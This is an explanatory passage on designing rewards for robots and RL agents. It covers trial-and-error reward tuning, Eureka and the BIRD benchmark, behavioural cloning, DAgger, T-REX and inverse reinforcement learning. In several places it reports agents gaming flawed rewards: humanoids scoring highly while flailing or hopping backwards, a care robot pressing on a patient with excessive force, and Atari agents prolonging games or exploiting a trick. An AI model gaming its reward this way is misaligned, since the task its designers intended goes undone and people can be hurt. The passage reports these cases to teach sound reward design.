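This is an easy mistake to make. Suppose a reward pays 10 for progress over a whole trip and subtracts 4 for a crash. Crashing halfway earns 5 − 4 = 1, while staying parked earns 0. Raising the penalty to 15 puts the two in the right order, since the crash now earns −10. But the car still takes too many risks. It is indifferent between parking and driving when

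$$G_{\text{parked}}=p\,G_{\text{success}}+(1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}},$$

where each $G$ is the total reward for a trip and $p$ is the chance of arriving safely. With the numbers above, $0=10p-10(1-p)$, so $p$ is 0.5 and the car should set off whenever its chance of crashing is below 50%. For the car to stay parked unless that chance is below 1 in 10,000, the penalty would have to be about 100,000.

None of the nine published rewards came close. Even the most cautious would favour driving over parking for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, by Knox and colleagues' rough estimate. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where this standard doesn't apply.)

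Designers have a reason to keep the crash penalty low, because an untrained car crashes constantly and may learn never to move if the penalty is 100,000. But tuning the penalty by trial and error tends to produce a value that gets one particular learner to drive, which may have little to do with how bad a crash is. Knox and colleagues suggest instead starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. They accept tuning when the designer is adjusting guidance kept separate from the true reward, or when watching the agent has taught the designer something about what the task requires.

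### Rewards that suit only one learner

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. They also watched 30 people design rewards this way. All 30 had studied or used reinforcement learning, and more than half were doctoral students. Each had an hour, received $40, and earned $10 more if their agent finished in the top ten.

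The task was a small grid game called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent scores a point for each of 200 steps on which it isn't hungry. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and on every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose a learning algorithm and its settings, and wrote a reward by filling in four numbers. One participant's choice looked like this:

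| State | The game's own score | The participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

The best policy under this reward is to drink forever and never eat, even though its ranking of the four states seems reasonable. The participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and having water matters more than having food. But the agent adds up its rewards over time, and it can earn 0.3 a step by standing at the water and drinking. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has only a 39% chance of reaching it before getting thirsty again, and it loses 1 a step while walking back hungry and thirsty. Edwards and colleagues' image reward had a similar flaw, because an agent could earn more by waiting near the goal than by finishing.

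Of the 30 participants, 83% judged states one at a time in this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. The final reward was correct for 83% of participants when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but for only 47% when food and water were in opposite corners. Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. Nearly all (97%) added guidance, although every available algorithm could learn from the game's own score.

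Booth and colleagues also checked whether participants had *overfitted* their rewards, tuning them so closely to one learning algorithm or its settings that they worked poorly with others. They retrained agents on each participant's rewards with three standard algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had rejected a reward that did clearly better than their submission with at least one of the algorithms. "Clearly better" meant a lead of 20,000 points over 5,000 games, which is only four extra steps without hunger per game, so the 68% includes some mild cases. In one of the severe cases, a participant rejected a reward that scored 138,092 with one of the algorithms and submitted one that scored 1,031.

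In a larger test without participants, they ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents learned the game with each, then changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the rewards again. The rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had an agreement score of 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Some of this disagreement is expected, because changing the discount factor can change which policy is best. Changing the learning rate cannot, yet the rankings for two learning rates scored only 0.11.

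These results come from one very simple game, and an hour is much less than an engineer would spend on a real project. But a robot's reward has many more than four numbers that an engineer could set wrong. Overfitting also makes published comparisons harder to trust, because a reward that researchers tuned with one algorithm gives that algorithm an advantage over the others they test on it.

### One room at a time

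Tuning is especially frustrating when one reward has to work in many places, because a change that fixes a robot's behaviour in one room can spoil it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let people write a separate reward for each room and used a program to combine them.

The program treats each reward as evidence about a single true reward. Let $\tilde w_i$ be the weights that the designer chose for room $i$, and let $\xi_i$ be the path the robot takes there with those weights. The probability that $w$ is the true set of weights is then

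$$P(w\mid\tilde w_1,\dots,\tilde w_N)\ \propto\ P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\exp\big(\beta R(\xi_i;w)\big)}{Z_i(w)}.$$

$R(\xi_i;w)$ is the reward of that path under $w$, $P(w)$ is the probability of $w$ before any evidence, and $\beta$ represents how good the designer is assumed to be at choosing weights. $Z_i(w)$ sums the same exponential over all the weights the designer could have chosen. A candidate $w$ therefore gains probability if the designer's paths score well under it compared with the paths other choices would have produced. If a room contains a vase but no person, the designer's choice there shows how far to stay from vases but not what weight to give people, which a choice in another room can show. In new rooms, the robot plans with the average of the probable weights.

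Ratner and colleagues compared setting reward weights one room at a time with setting them for all rooms together. Thirty people used sliders to set the weights both ways for a grid navigation task, and 60 did so for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Working one room at a time took 51.4% less time on average, and participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. In new rooms, the resulting weights also reduced the robot's shortfall from the best possible reward by 69.8%.

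In further tests on the grid, the method had a clear advantage when each room contained three or four of the five relevant features, but did about the same as ordinary tuning when a room contained two or all five. The saving in time was significant with five rooms but not with three, seven or nine. Participants could see the path the robot was supposed to take. This made the results comparable, but it means the study measured only the effort of finding numbers that produce a known behaviour, not the effort of deciding what the behaviour should be.

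Designers can't test a reward in every situation, and they often discover a flaw only after the robot is in use. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) describe a program that tracks which rewards could plausibly be the true one, given what the designer has written so far. It then proposes the test situation that should narrow them down the most.

Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution tested the method by writing rewards for a simulated car that had to change lanes among other cars and traffic cones. They revised the rewards over four rounds. The next traffic scene was random, crowded or the one the program rated most informative. The scenes rated most informative led to rewards with the fewest violations in new traffic, as measured by seven tests for faults such as collisions and leaving the road.

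In some of the scenes that the experts rated worst, the car passed all seven tests. In three of those scenes, it narrowly avoided a collision. The experts recognised this as bad driving, but none of the tests covered it.

### Handing the loop to a language model

These methods help a person tune a reward. A better case for keeping written rewards is that a language model can now do most of the writing and tuning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, built the system that most later work starts from. They describe the problem as a search for

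$$R^*=\arg\max_{R}\,F\big(\mathcal{A}_M(R)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ is the policy that a learning algorithm produces in environment $M$ with reward $R$, and $F$ is a *fitness function* that scores the finished policy. For the cup, $F$ could be the share of attempts that end with the cup on the shelf. That score may be too sparse to learn from, but it is good enough for comparing policies after training.

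Eureka gives the language model, OpenAI's GPT-4 in the original experiments, a one-line description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that defines the available variables. The model writes 16 reward functions as Python programs. Eureka trains a policy with each, scores the policies with $F$, and keeps the best reward. It then gives the model that reward, along with a record of how each term and the fitness score changed during training, and prompts it for 16 new versions. The record helps show why a reward failed, which $F$ alone doesn't. If the term for lifting the cup stays at zero throughout training, for example, the model can revise that term. Without the record, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

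In one example, the model revised the reward for a robot hand that has to turn an object. It changed the scale inside an exponential from 20 to 30, replaced the raw distance between the fingertips and the object with an exponential that is highest when they touch, and added a penalty for spinning too fast. Peng and colleagues made the same kinds of choices by hand for *DeepMimic*.

Each search consisted of five rounds of 16 rewards, or 80 training runs, and Ma and colleagues repeated the search five times, for a total of 400 runs per task. This was feasible because their simulator runs on graphics processors, which makes training up to a thousand times faster. Across 29 tasks with ten kinds of simulated robot, Eureka's rewards outperformed the original ones on 83% of tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The comparison favoured the humans in one respect, because reinforcement learning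 researchers had written the original rewards and the training settings had been tuned to suit them, but those researchers are unlikely to have tried hundreds of versions.

Eureka did better still when it started from a human-written reward, even a poor one. Ma and colleagues suggest that people are good at knowing which variables matter but less good at building a reward from them. This fits the Hungry Thirsty results, where participants had all the right variables but still chose reward values that led the agent to learn to stand at the water.

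### How reliable the automated loop is

Many variants of Eureka followed, each with its own tasks and settings, which made them hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, presents BIRD, a benchmark that runs them all in the same framework. According to the paper's summary of earlier work, rewards from such systems "typically far surpass human-written ones".

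The rewards a language model writes vary widely in quality. In one round of Eureka on a task where a robot arm presses a button, the model wrote eight rewards, and all eight passed the checks on their code. The best produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded. Eureka therefore depends on training a policy with every candidate reward and discarding the failures.

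Searching for a good reward takes a lot of computing. A typical search in BIRD trains 40 policies. On HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid, 93 searches took about 2,200 hours on high-end graphics processors, or roughly a day per search. A day of computing costs much less than weeks of an engineer's time, but the search requires a good simulator, because a real robot arm can't practise a task from scratch 40 times just to compare rewards.

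The BIRD researchers also tested 30 design choices from published systems and their own ideas. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the policy that scored highest on its own reward during training, instead of the last version
- summarising the feedback to the language model
- using task success as the score
- showing the model the last four turns of its history

The others had small or uncertain effects, though a test on nine tasks doesn't prove that they are useless. They included three ways of keeping the best reward from earlier rounds. *R²E* (2026) presents this as an important improvement, because Eureka builds each new round on the previous one even if the results have become worse. *MLREF* (2026) reuses parts of reward functions instead of whole ones. It reports gains of 25.2% on locomotion and 6.6% on manipulation over the best earlier language-model methods.

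Eureka needs a fitness function, but some newer systems do without one. They show frames from a video of the trained policy to a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text, and ask it to rate how well the robot did the task. One such system, which the BIRD researchers built after trying 24 configurations, ranked second overall among the eight they compared, above all but one of the systems that had access to a score. However, the model gets worse at choosing between policies as they improve. Its ratings of poor policies were about as close to the benchmark score as human ratings were, but for the best policies its average error was about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for people.

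### High scores and bad behaviour

Two of the BIRD researchers watched 257 clips of trained policies and rated how completely each one did its task. For most clips they also rated how natural the behaviour looked. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Benchmark | Correlation | Average score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
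| Meta-World (robot arm) | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies) | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax (robots that care for a patient) | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The two lowest correlations seem to have opposite causes. On HumanoidBench, the score was too high for some policies. Nine of the 67 earned more than 75% of the *reference reward*, which comes with the benchmark, but the raters found all nine unnatural, and some flailed wildly instead of walking. The researchers also wrote two simple programs that earned about as much by hopping backwards or rocking in place, so the problem was not just a quirk of training. People had written the reference reward, and the language model's rewards were selected for doing well on it, so its flaws carried over to the search.

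On Assistax, the people were too generous because they could see the robot's arm reach the patient and hold a plausible position, but often couldn't tell whether the tool was touching the right spot or how hard it was pressing. One policy for scratching an itch scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, about the weight of a 300-kilogram object. The force is available in the simulator, but someone has to realise that it matters and include a limit on it in the score.

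The study was small, and both raters were co-authors. They agreed well on whether a policy had completed its task (correlation 0.83) but less well on whether it looked natural (0.54). HumanoidBench contributed only two tasks. Still, the conclusion about its nine high-scoring policies doesn't depend much on fine judgements, since few people would accept hopping backwards as a normal way to walk. The BIRD researchers expect stronger language models to widen the gap between score and natural behaviour unless naturalness becomes part of the score or the feedback.

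Automation has therefore taken over most of the coding and the search for weights, and usually does both better than people. Someone still has to know what counts as a good result, which can be hard to describe before seeing a bad one. Ma and colleagues had Eureka teach a simulated humanoid to run, but replaced the fitness score with feedback from a person who watched each version and typed what to change. The result was slightly slower than Eureka's usual runner, but its gait was steadier and safer. When 20 other people compared videos of the two, a large majority preferred it.

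## Choosing what to learn: the behaviour or the reward

People can often demonstrate a good result even when they can't write down what counts as one. An engineer can then train the agent to copy the demonstrated actions, or fit a reward to the demonstrations and let the agent find its own actions.

### Copying the actions

Behavioural cloning learns from pairs taken from the recordings: what the robot's camera and sensors picked up at one moment, $o_t$, and the command the person gave, $a_t$. Training then adjusts the policy $\pi$ to make the recorded commands as probable as possible:

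$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\sum_{(o_t,a_t)}\log\pi(a_t\mid o_t)$$

This is the same supervised learning that teaches a network to label photographs, except that a wrong command changes what the robot sees next, while a wrong label has no effect on the next photograph. If the arm drifts two centimetres to the left of the cup, the camera shows a view that appears in none of the recordings, because the person never drifted. The policy is more likely to make another mistake there, which takes it further from anything it has learned.

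*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound on how bad this can get. The bound assumes that the policy picks a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ in situations like the demonstrated ones, that the task takes $T$ steps, and that a bad step adds at most 1 to the total loss.

1. While the robot is still on the demonstrated path, each step brings a chance of about $\varepsilon$ of leaving it. Over the whole task, the chance of leaving is at most $T\varepsilon$.
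2. Off the path, the demonstrations give no guidance. In the worst case every remaining step is bad, which costs at most $T$.
3. The expected extra cost is therefore at most $T\varepsilon\times T=T^2\varepsilon$.

With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the bound is 100, the same total as getting every step wrong, so it guarantees nothing. It overcounts because a mistake at step 90 can't affect the first 89 steps. If every step after the first mistake is also wrong, the chance that step $t$ is wrong is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$, and summing this over all steps gives the last column below.

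| Error per step | Steps | Expected bad steps if mistakes have no after-effects | Expected bad steps if the first mistake ruins the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 37 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 0.2 | 19 |

In the last two rows, doubling the length of the task almost quadruples the damage. The damage grows more slowly in most real tasks, but Ross and colleagues point to problems where it does grow with the square of the length.

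### Corrections from the expert

Collecting more demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues had a person steer a kart around a racing-game track that floats in space, and trained a simple controller to copy the steering. The controller fell off the track as often when trained on many laps as when trained on a few. The laps were nearly identical, and they didn't show how to recover from a bad position.

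Their remedy was DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It starts with a policy cloned from the expert's demonstrations. The policy then drives, and the expert supplies the right action for each situation it encounters. The program adds these answers to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats the process. With one lap per round, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never fell off after 15.

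Another test of DAgger used Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so a Mario trained only on the planner's play had no examples of what to do right up against one, and often got stuck there. DAgger added those examples.

With DAgger, the extra cost is at most about $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can always recover at a cost of 5, an error rate of 1% over 100 steps adds at most about 5. But when the expert can't undo a mistake, such as breaking the cup, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the advantage over plain cloning disappears. It is also harder to keep $\varepsilon$ low, because it covers the situations the policy gets into as well as the expert's tidier ones.

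DAgger's main drawback is that the expert has to keep supplying correct actions during training. In a variant called HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes over when it goes wrong. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) reports that successive rounds of HG-DAgger mostly fixed basic failures, such as missing a hole when inserting a part.

### When cloning is enough

The squared bound is a worst case, and theorists disagree about how much it applies to current methods. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proved that cloning with the logarithmic formula above can do much better. If the expert always does the same thing in the same state, the reward lost relative to the expert grows only in proportion to the task's length. If the total reward has a fixed cap, such as 1 for success, the loss does not depend on the length. The proof assumes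 that the policy network can represent the expert's behaviour exactly and that the same network acts at every step.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) objects that this theory fits discrete choices, such as pressing a button, better than continuous ones, such as how far to turn a joint. It cites a proof that, for continuous actions, changing the learning procedure alone cannot rule out exponentially growing errors. Both results can be true, because the second concerns the worst case. Foster and colleagues also cloned a simulated walker with continuous actions, and the clone's shortfall did not grow with the length of the walk.

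On robot arms, the simplest form of cloning can fail almost completely. In *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026), policies that predicted one action at a time succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, averaged over 51 manipulation tasks. The best of five improved versions reached 9.8%.

Nearly every large robot policy of recent years instead predicts a sequence of actions, called an *action chunk*, and carries out some or all of it before using a new camera image, according to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026). To test one popular explanation of why this helps, that fewer decisions mean fewer chances to go wrong, Lazzati and colleagues trained policies on 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. A policy that made a fresh decision at every step, but based it on an image from several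 steps earlier, did at least as well as one that used chunks. Human commands were easier to predict from a slightly old image than from the current one, and acting on older images also reduced compounding errors. In other tests, chunking also made policies more robust, because a network that learns to predict actions at many different delays behaves like an average of several policies.

The amount of data matters too. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* examined how many actions a robot should carry out before looking again. Compounding errors greatly affected the best number only with the smallest dataset, which had 100 demonstrations. Cloning can therefore be enough when the demonstrations are good and plentiful and the robot will work in conditions like those in the recordings.

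### What a reward adds and what it costs

A reward can still apply when conditions change, as in the raised-shelf example, so the agent can practise again without new recordings. A reward that depends only on what is visible can also be learned from video. A video of someone shelving a cup shows where the cup should go, even though it contains no motor commands for a robot to copy.

An agent with a reward can also become better than its demonstrator. Mu and Su (2023) point out in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* that a cloned agent can't. But learning a reward doesn't automatically remove this limit. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) explain in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that most methods of inferring a reward from demonstrations look for one under which the demonstrator appears nearly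 perfect. If the demonstrator hesitates before every grasp, such a reward may well favour hesitating.

The agent then has to practise. Brown and colleagues trained their agents on 50 million frames of each Atari game, more than nine days of play at 60 frames a second. That much practice is easy in a simulator, but a real robot arm would wear out or break things. *RoboFFT* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from scratch as often impractical for long manipulation tasks, and cloning a policy first and then improving it as more practical.

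Practice also exposes mistakes in the reward. Cloning doesn't train a policy to exploit them, but reinforcement learning favours whatever behaviour scores highly. In *DeepMimic*, for example, the character learned to run to the target instead of throwing the ball.

### Comparisons on the same task

*A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (Jain, Mohta and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches using the same demonstrations. The cloned policies were *diffusion policies*, networks that produce actions by gradually refining random noise. The alternative, SAILOR, starts from the same kind of policy but adds a learned reward model, which scores how closely a state resembles those in the demonstrations, and a learned world model, which predicts the results of actions. The base policy proposes a plan, and SAILOR tries out many small corrections to it in the world model, carries out the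 first step of the best version, and then plans again.

SAILOR had a higher success rate than the cloned policies on all 12 simulated manipulation tasks and at every dataset size Jain and colleagues tried. When they gave the cloned policies more demonstrations on some of the tasks, the policies stopped improving after about 100. They remained behind even with 200, roughly ten times as many as SAILOR had. Jain and colleagues also checked whether the search exploited flaws in the reward, and found that trying eight times as many corrections as in training didn't reduce success.

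Both methods had the same demonstrations, but only SAILOR could practise in the simulator. The learned reward also wasn't the only reason for its success. A policy trained directly on a learned reward, without a world model, did not match SAILOR even with five times as much practice.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, studied a much larger policy, OpenVLA, which takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. It had to pick up an object and place it in a container, again in simulation. They trained one version by cloning demonstrations from a motion-planning program, and it stopped improving at about 16,000 demonstrations. The other version started from 140 demonstrations and then practised with a hand-written reward of 0.1 for holding the right object and 1 for placing it.

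In the training conditions, the two versions did about equally well. On unseen objects and tables, the one trained on a reward did 42.6% better. The advantage varied with what had changed:

| Change from training | Result of training on a reward, compared with cloning |
|---|---|
| New tables, textures and image noise | About the same |
| New objects, containers and wordings | Better |
| New starting positions, or an object that moves during the attempt | Much better |

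The cloned robot sometimes kept trying to grasp an object it was already holding. The version trained on a reward had learned to recover from failed grasps, probably because it had experienced many of them during training, whereas the planner's demonstrations contained none. The result supports training on a reward, but it does not necessarily support learning that reward, since a simulator can check directly whether the object is in the container.

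The benefit depends on the cloned policy the agent starts from. In *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (2026), one common training method often failed when the starting policy succeeded only about 10% of the time, but worked on the same task with a better starting policy. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) gave a real robot arm ten demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot, then 100 practice attempts. Practice raised the success rate by 10% after ordinary cloning, and by 30% after a form of cloning designed to prepare the policy for further training.

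### What to collect

*Teleoperated demonstrations*, in which a person steers the robot, record the robot's own actions, so they work for either approach, but they take a lot of human time. Libero, the benchmark that Lazzati and colleagues used, has 50 demonstrations for each of its 130 tasks, or 6,500 in total. Demonstrations can also be clumsy. A 2019 Stanford AI Lab blog post describes a user with extensive experience of controlling robots who steered an arm with a joystick. The arm moved choppily and didn't quite reach its target. A demonstration shows one way to do a task in detail, but it doesn't show which parts the person intended and which were mistakes.

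*Human video* is easier to collect, because people can film themselves without a robot and a lot of footage already exists. It shows how the objects should move and in what order, but not the forces or motor commands. Somebody still has to work out how a gripper can do what a hand did.

*Example end states* are pictures of the finished job. Mu and Su describe how to turn them into a reward by training a classifier to distinguish images of the goal, taken from successful attempts, from images taken from failed ones. The pictures show what the finished job looks like, but not how to get there or what the robot should avoid damaging on the way.

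In *pairwise comparisons*, a person watches two attempts and picks the better one, which requires no skill at controlling the robot. The answers tend to be more accurate than demonstrations, but each gives very little information. In the Stanford work, a program chose each new pair to be as informative as possible given the earlier answers. Each choice took about 45 seconds, so twenty comparisons would mean 15 minutes of waiting.

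The Stanford researchers combined the two types of data in a method called DemPref, which uses demonstrations to narrow down the possible rewards and then comparisons to choose among them. Fifteen people used it to train an arm to reach a target around an obstacle. In a slightly different setting, they overwhelmingly preferred the resulting behaviour to that of a robot trained from demonstrations alone. One robot trained only from demonstrations avoided the obstacle so strongly that it never went for the target. However, participants didn't find DemPref easier to use, largely because they had to wait.

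### From comparisons to a reward

To learn from comparisons, a program needs to connect each choice to the reward. The usual link is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which some developers of general-purpose robot reward models also use. It gives the probability that a person prefers attempt $A$ to attempt $B$ as

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}},$$

where $R(A)$ is the total learned reward over attempt $A$.

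Suppose that in one clip the arm lifts the cup and carries it towards the shelf, and the current reward model gives the three steps 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, a total of 1.5. In the other clip the arm lifts the cup and drops it, for 0.2, 0.5 and −0.2, a total of 0.5. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

$$\frac{e^{1.5}}{e^{1.5}+e^{0.5}}=\frac{4.48}{4.48+1.65}\approx 0.73.$$

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the person's choice. If the person picks the first clip, this penalty is 0.31, and training slightly widens the gap between the clips' scores. If the person picks the second, the penalty is 1.31, and training pushes the scores more strongly the other way.

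Only the difference between the totals affects the probability, so adding 1 to the reward for every step would leave all the predictions unchanged if the clips are equally long. But the added reward can still change what the agent does if finishing the task ends the attempt. An agent that earns something at every step may do best by never finishing, as with the image reward of Edwards and colleagues.

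### Going beyond the best demonstration

*Ranked demonstrations* supply many comparisons, since ranking 12 attempts orders 66 pairs. T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation), by Brown and colleagues, cuts short clips from ranked attempts and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to train a network to give higher total reward to clips from higher-ranked attempts. An agent then practises with the network's output as its reward. The method doesn't use the demonstrator's actions.

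The ranking allows the agent to surpass its examples. Suppose the shelf is 60 centimetres away and three poor attempts carry the cup 10, 20 and 30 centimetres towards it. To put them in the right order, the network has to reward something that increases from the worst attempt to the best. If it rewards the distance covered, carrying the cup the full 60 centimetres earns more than any of the demonstrations did. But if the better attempts also lasted longer, a reward for taking more time would fit the ranking equally well, and the agent might learn to waste time instead.

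Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, using 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained agents, ranked by true score. For five of these games, the table gives each learning method's average score from the best of three training runs. The cloning method first had to infer the actions, which were missing from the demonstrations.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Cloning from video |
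|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 |
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games but failed completely on Hero. The comparison with cloning is somewhat unfair, because the cloning method copied good and bad demonstrations alike without using the ranking. The learned rewards also had some problems that the scores don't show. In Pong, the reward favoured longer games, so the agent kept playing without winning or losing by much. In Q*bert, the reward was a poor predictor of the scores of better play, and the agent got its high score with a repeatable trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations, luring an enemy off the edge.

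The ranking doesn't have to be perfect. In a simulated hopping task, T-REX still worked with up to about 15% of the pairs in the wrong order. Brown and colleagues also paid online workers to compare the Atari demonstrations, collecting six answers per pair. The majority choices were right only 63% to 88% of the time, depending on the game, but T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. The researchers also tried ranking attempts by when they happened, assuming that a learner improves with time. In most of the simulated walking and running tests, this worked about as well as the true ranking, without anyone having to label the attempts.

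These robot experiments still kept one hand-written term, a penalty for effort. A ranking shows which attempts are better but not which differences between them matter, so people may still need to rule out some irrelevant differences themselves.

### Which to try first

| Situation | Reasonable first choice |
|---|---|
| Good demonstrations with actions, and conditions that will stay much the same | Cloning with action chunks |
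| The cloned robot can't recover from small mistakes, and an expert is available | Corrections, as in DAgger |
| The cloned robot often succeeds but struggles with new objects or positions, and can practise safely | Further training on a reward, hand-written if success is easy to check |
| Clumsy demonstrations, but people can tell better attempts from worse | A reward learned from rankings or comparisons |
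| Only video without actions, and a simulator or robot to practise on | A reward learned from the video |
| No simulator and no safe way to practise | Cloning, with more varied demonstrations |

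## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

T-REX needs someone to rank the attempts. Inverse reinforcement learning usually uses only a set of demonstrations that are all supposed to be good. According to *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), Rudolf Kalman posed a version of the problem in 1964 under the earlier name *inverse optimal control*.

The main difficulty is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. Some of them are useless for training an agent, so every method needs a rule for choosing among them.

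### Which rewards fit a demonstration

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell began with the easiest case, in which there are finitely many states, the transition probabilities are known, and the demonstrator's choice in every state is known and never a mistake. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) derives the conditions a reward must meet in this case.

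Let $r$ be a list of rewards, one for each state. Let $P_*$ be the table of transition probabilities when the agent takes the demonstrated action in each state, and $P_a$ the same table for some other action $a$. The value of a state, $v$, is the discounted reward the demonstrator collects from there onwards. It equals the reward in that state plus the discounted value of wherever the demonstrator goes next:

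$$v=r+\gamma P_*v\quad\Longrightarrow\quad v=(I-\gamma P_*)^{-1}r$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The demonstrated action is optimal if no other action leads, on average, to more valuable states. For every other action $a$, and in every state, this requires

$$(P_*-P_a)(I-\gamma P_*)^{-1}r\ \ge\ 0.$$

Suppose a cup can be in only two places, on the table or on the shelf, and the robot can either move it or leave it alone. The demonstrator moves the cup from the table to the shelf and then leaves it there. The shelf is worth $r_{\text{shelf}}/(1-\gamma)$, because the cup stays there forever, and the table is worth $r_{\text{table}}+\gamma r_{\text{shelf}}/(1-\gamma)$. The demonstrator's choices are optimal if the shelf is worth at least as much as the table, which simplifies to

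$$r_{\text{shelf}}\ge r_{\text{table}}.$$

A reward of 1 for the shelf and 0 for the table passes, as do 1,000 for the shelf and 999 for the table, and 0 for both. Any constant reward, such as 0 for everything, passes in every problem of this kind because it makes all policies equally good, including the demonstrated one. An agent trained on a constant reward would not learn to prefer the shelf.

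Ng and Russell therefore looked for the reward that makes the demonstrator's choices better than the alternatives by the widest margin. Their method adds up, over all states, the difference between the value of the demonstrated action and that of the next-best one. It then subtracts a penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute rewards, which favours rewards that are zero in most states. It also caps the size of each reward, since otherwise the margin could grow without limit.

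For the cup, the margin is $r_{\text{shelf}}-r_{\text{table}}$ in both states, so the method maximises

$$2(r_{\text{shelf}}-r_{\text{table}})-\lambda\big(|r_{\text{shelf}}|+|r_{\text{table}}|\big).$$

When rewards must lie between −1 and 1, a $\lambda$ below 2 gives the shelf a reward of 1 and the table a reward of −1. A $\lambda$ above 2 gives both a reward of 0, which is the useless reward again. The demonstration established only that the shelf is no worse than the table. The numbers come from the limits and the penalty, which a person set.

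Zhu and colleagues proved that every such problem has a critical value of $\lambda$ above which the answer is all zeros. They suggest searching for a value just below it, which gives the simplest reward that still explains something. The problem is *convex*, so a solver can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally best, and they wrote it in a form that standard software accepts. Their intended users are psychologists and neuroscientists who infer what an animal wants from its behaviour and need the same answer each time they run the analysis.

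The test used a 16-by-16 grid where each move had a 10% chance of going in a random direction. Given the best policy for a hidden reward, the program inferred a reward in 1.65 seconds. The best policy for the inferred reward chose the same action as the original policy in 94% of states. That is a good result, but the program had the demonstrator's choice for all 256 states and the exact transition probabilities, and a video of someone in a kitchen would provide neither.

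A single reward can also fail to explain a demonstrator whose goals change. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a snake chases a piece of food that reappears somewhere else each time the snake eats it. The snake goes left through a square on one trip and right on the next, so only a trivial reward makes all its moves optimal. They split the recording at the moments when the food moved and fitted a separate reward to each part. In this example they gave the program those moments, but with a real animal somebody would have to estimate them first.

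### Matching the demonstrator's averages

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave up on finding the true reward and asked only for a policy that does as well under it as the demonstrator. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$. For a car, the features $\phi$ might record which lane it is in and whether it has just hit something. The expected return of a policy $\pi$ is then

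$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tR(s_t)\Big]=w\cdot\mu(\pi),\qquad \mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\Big].$$

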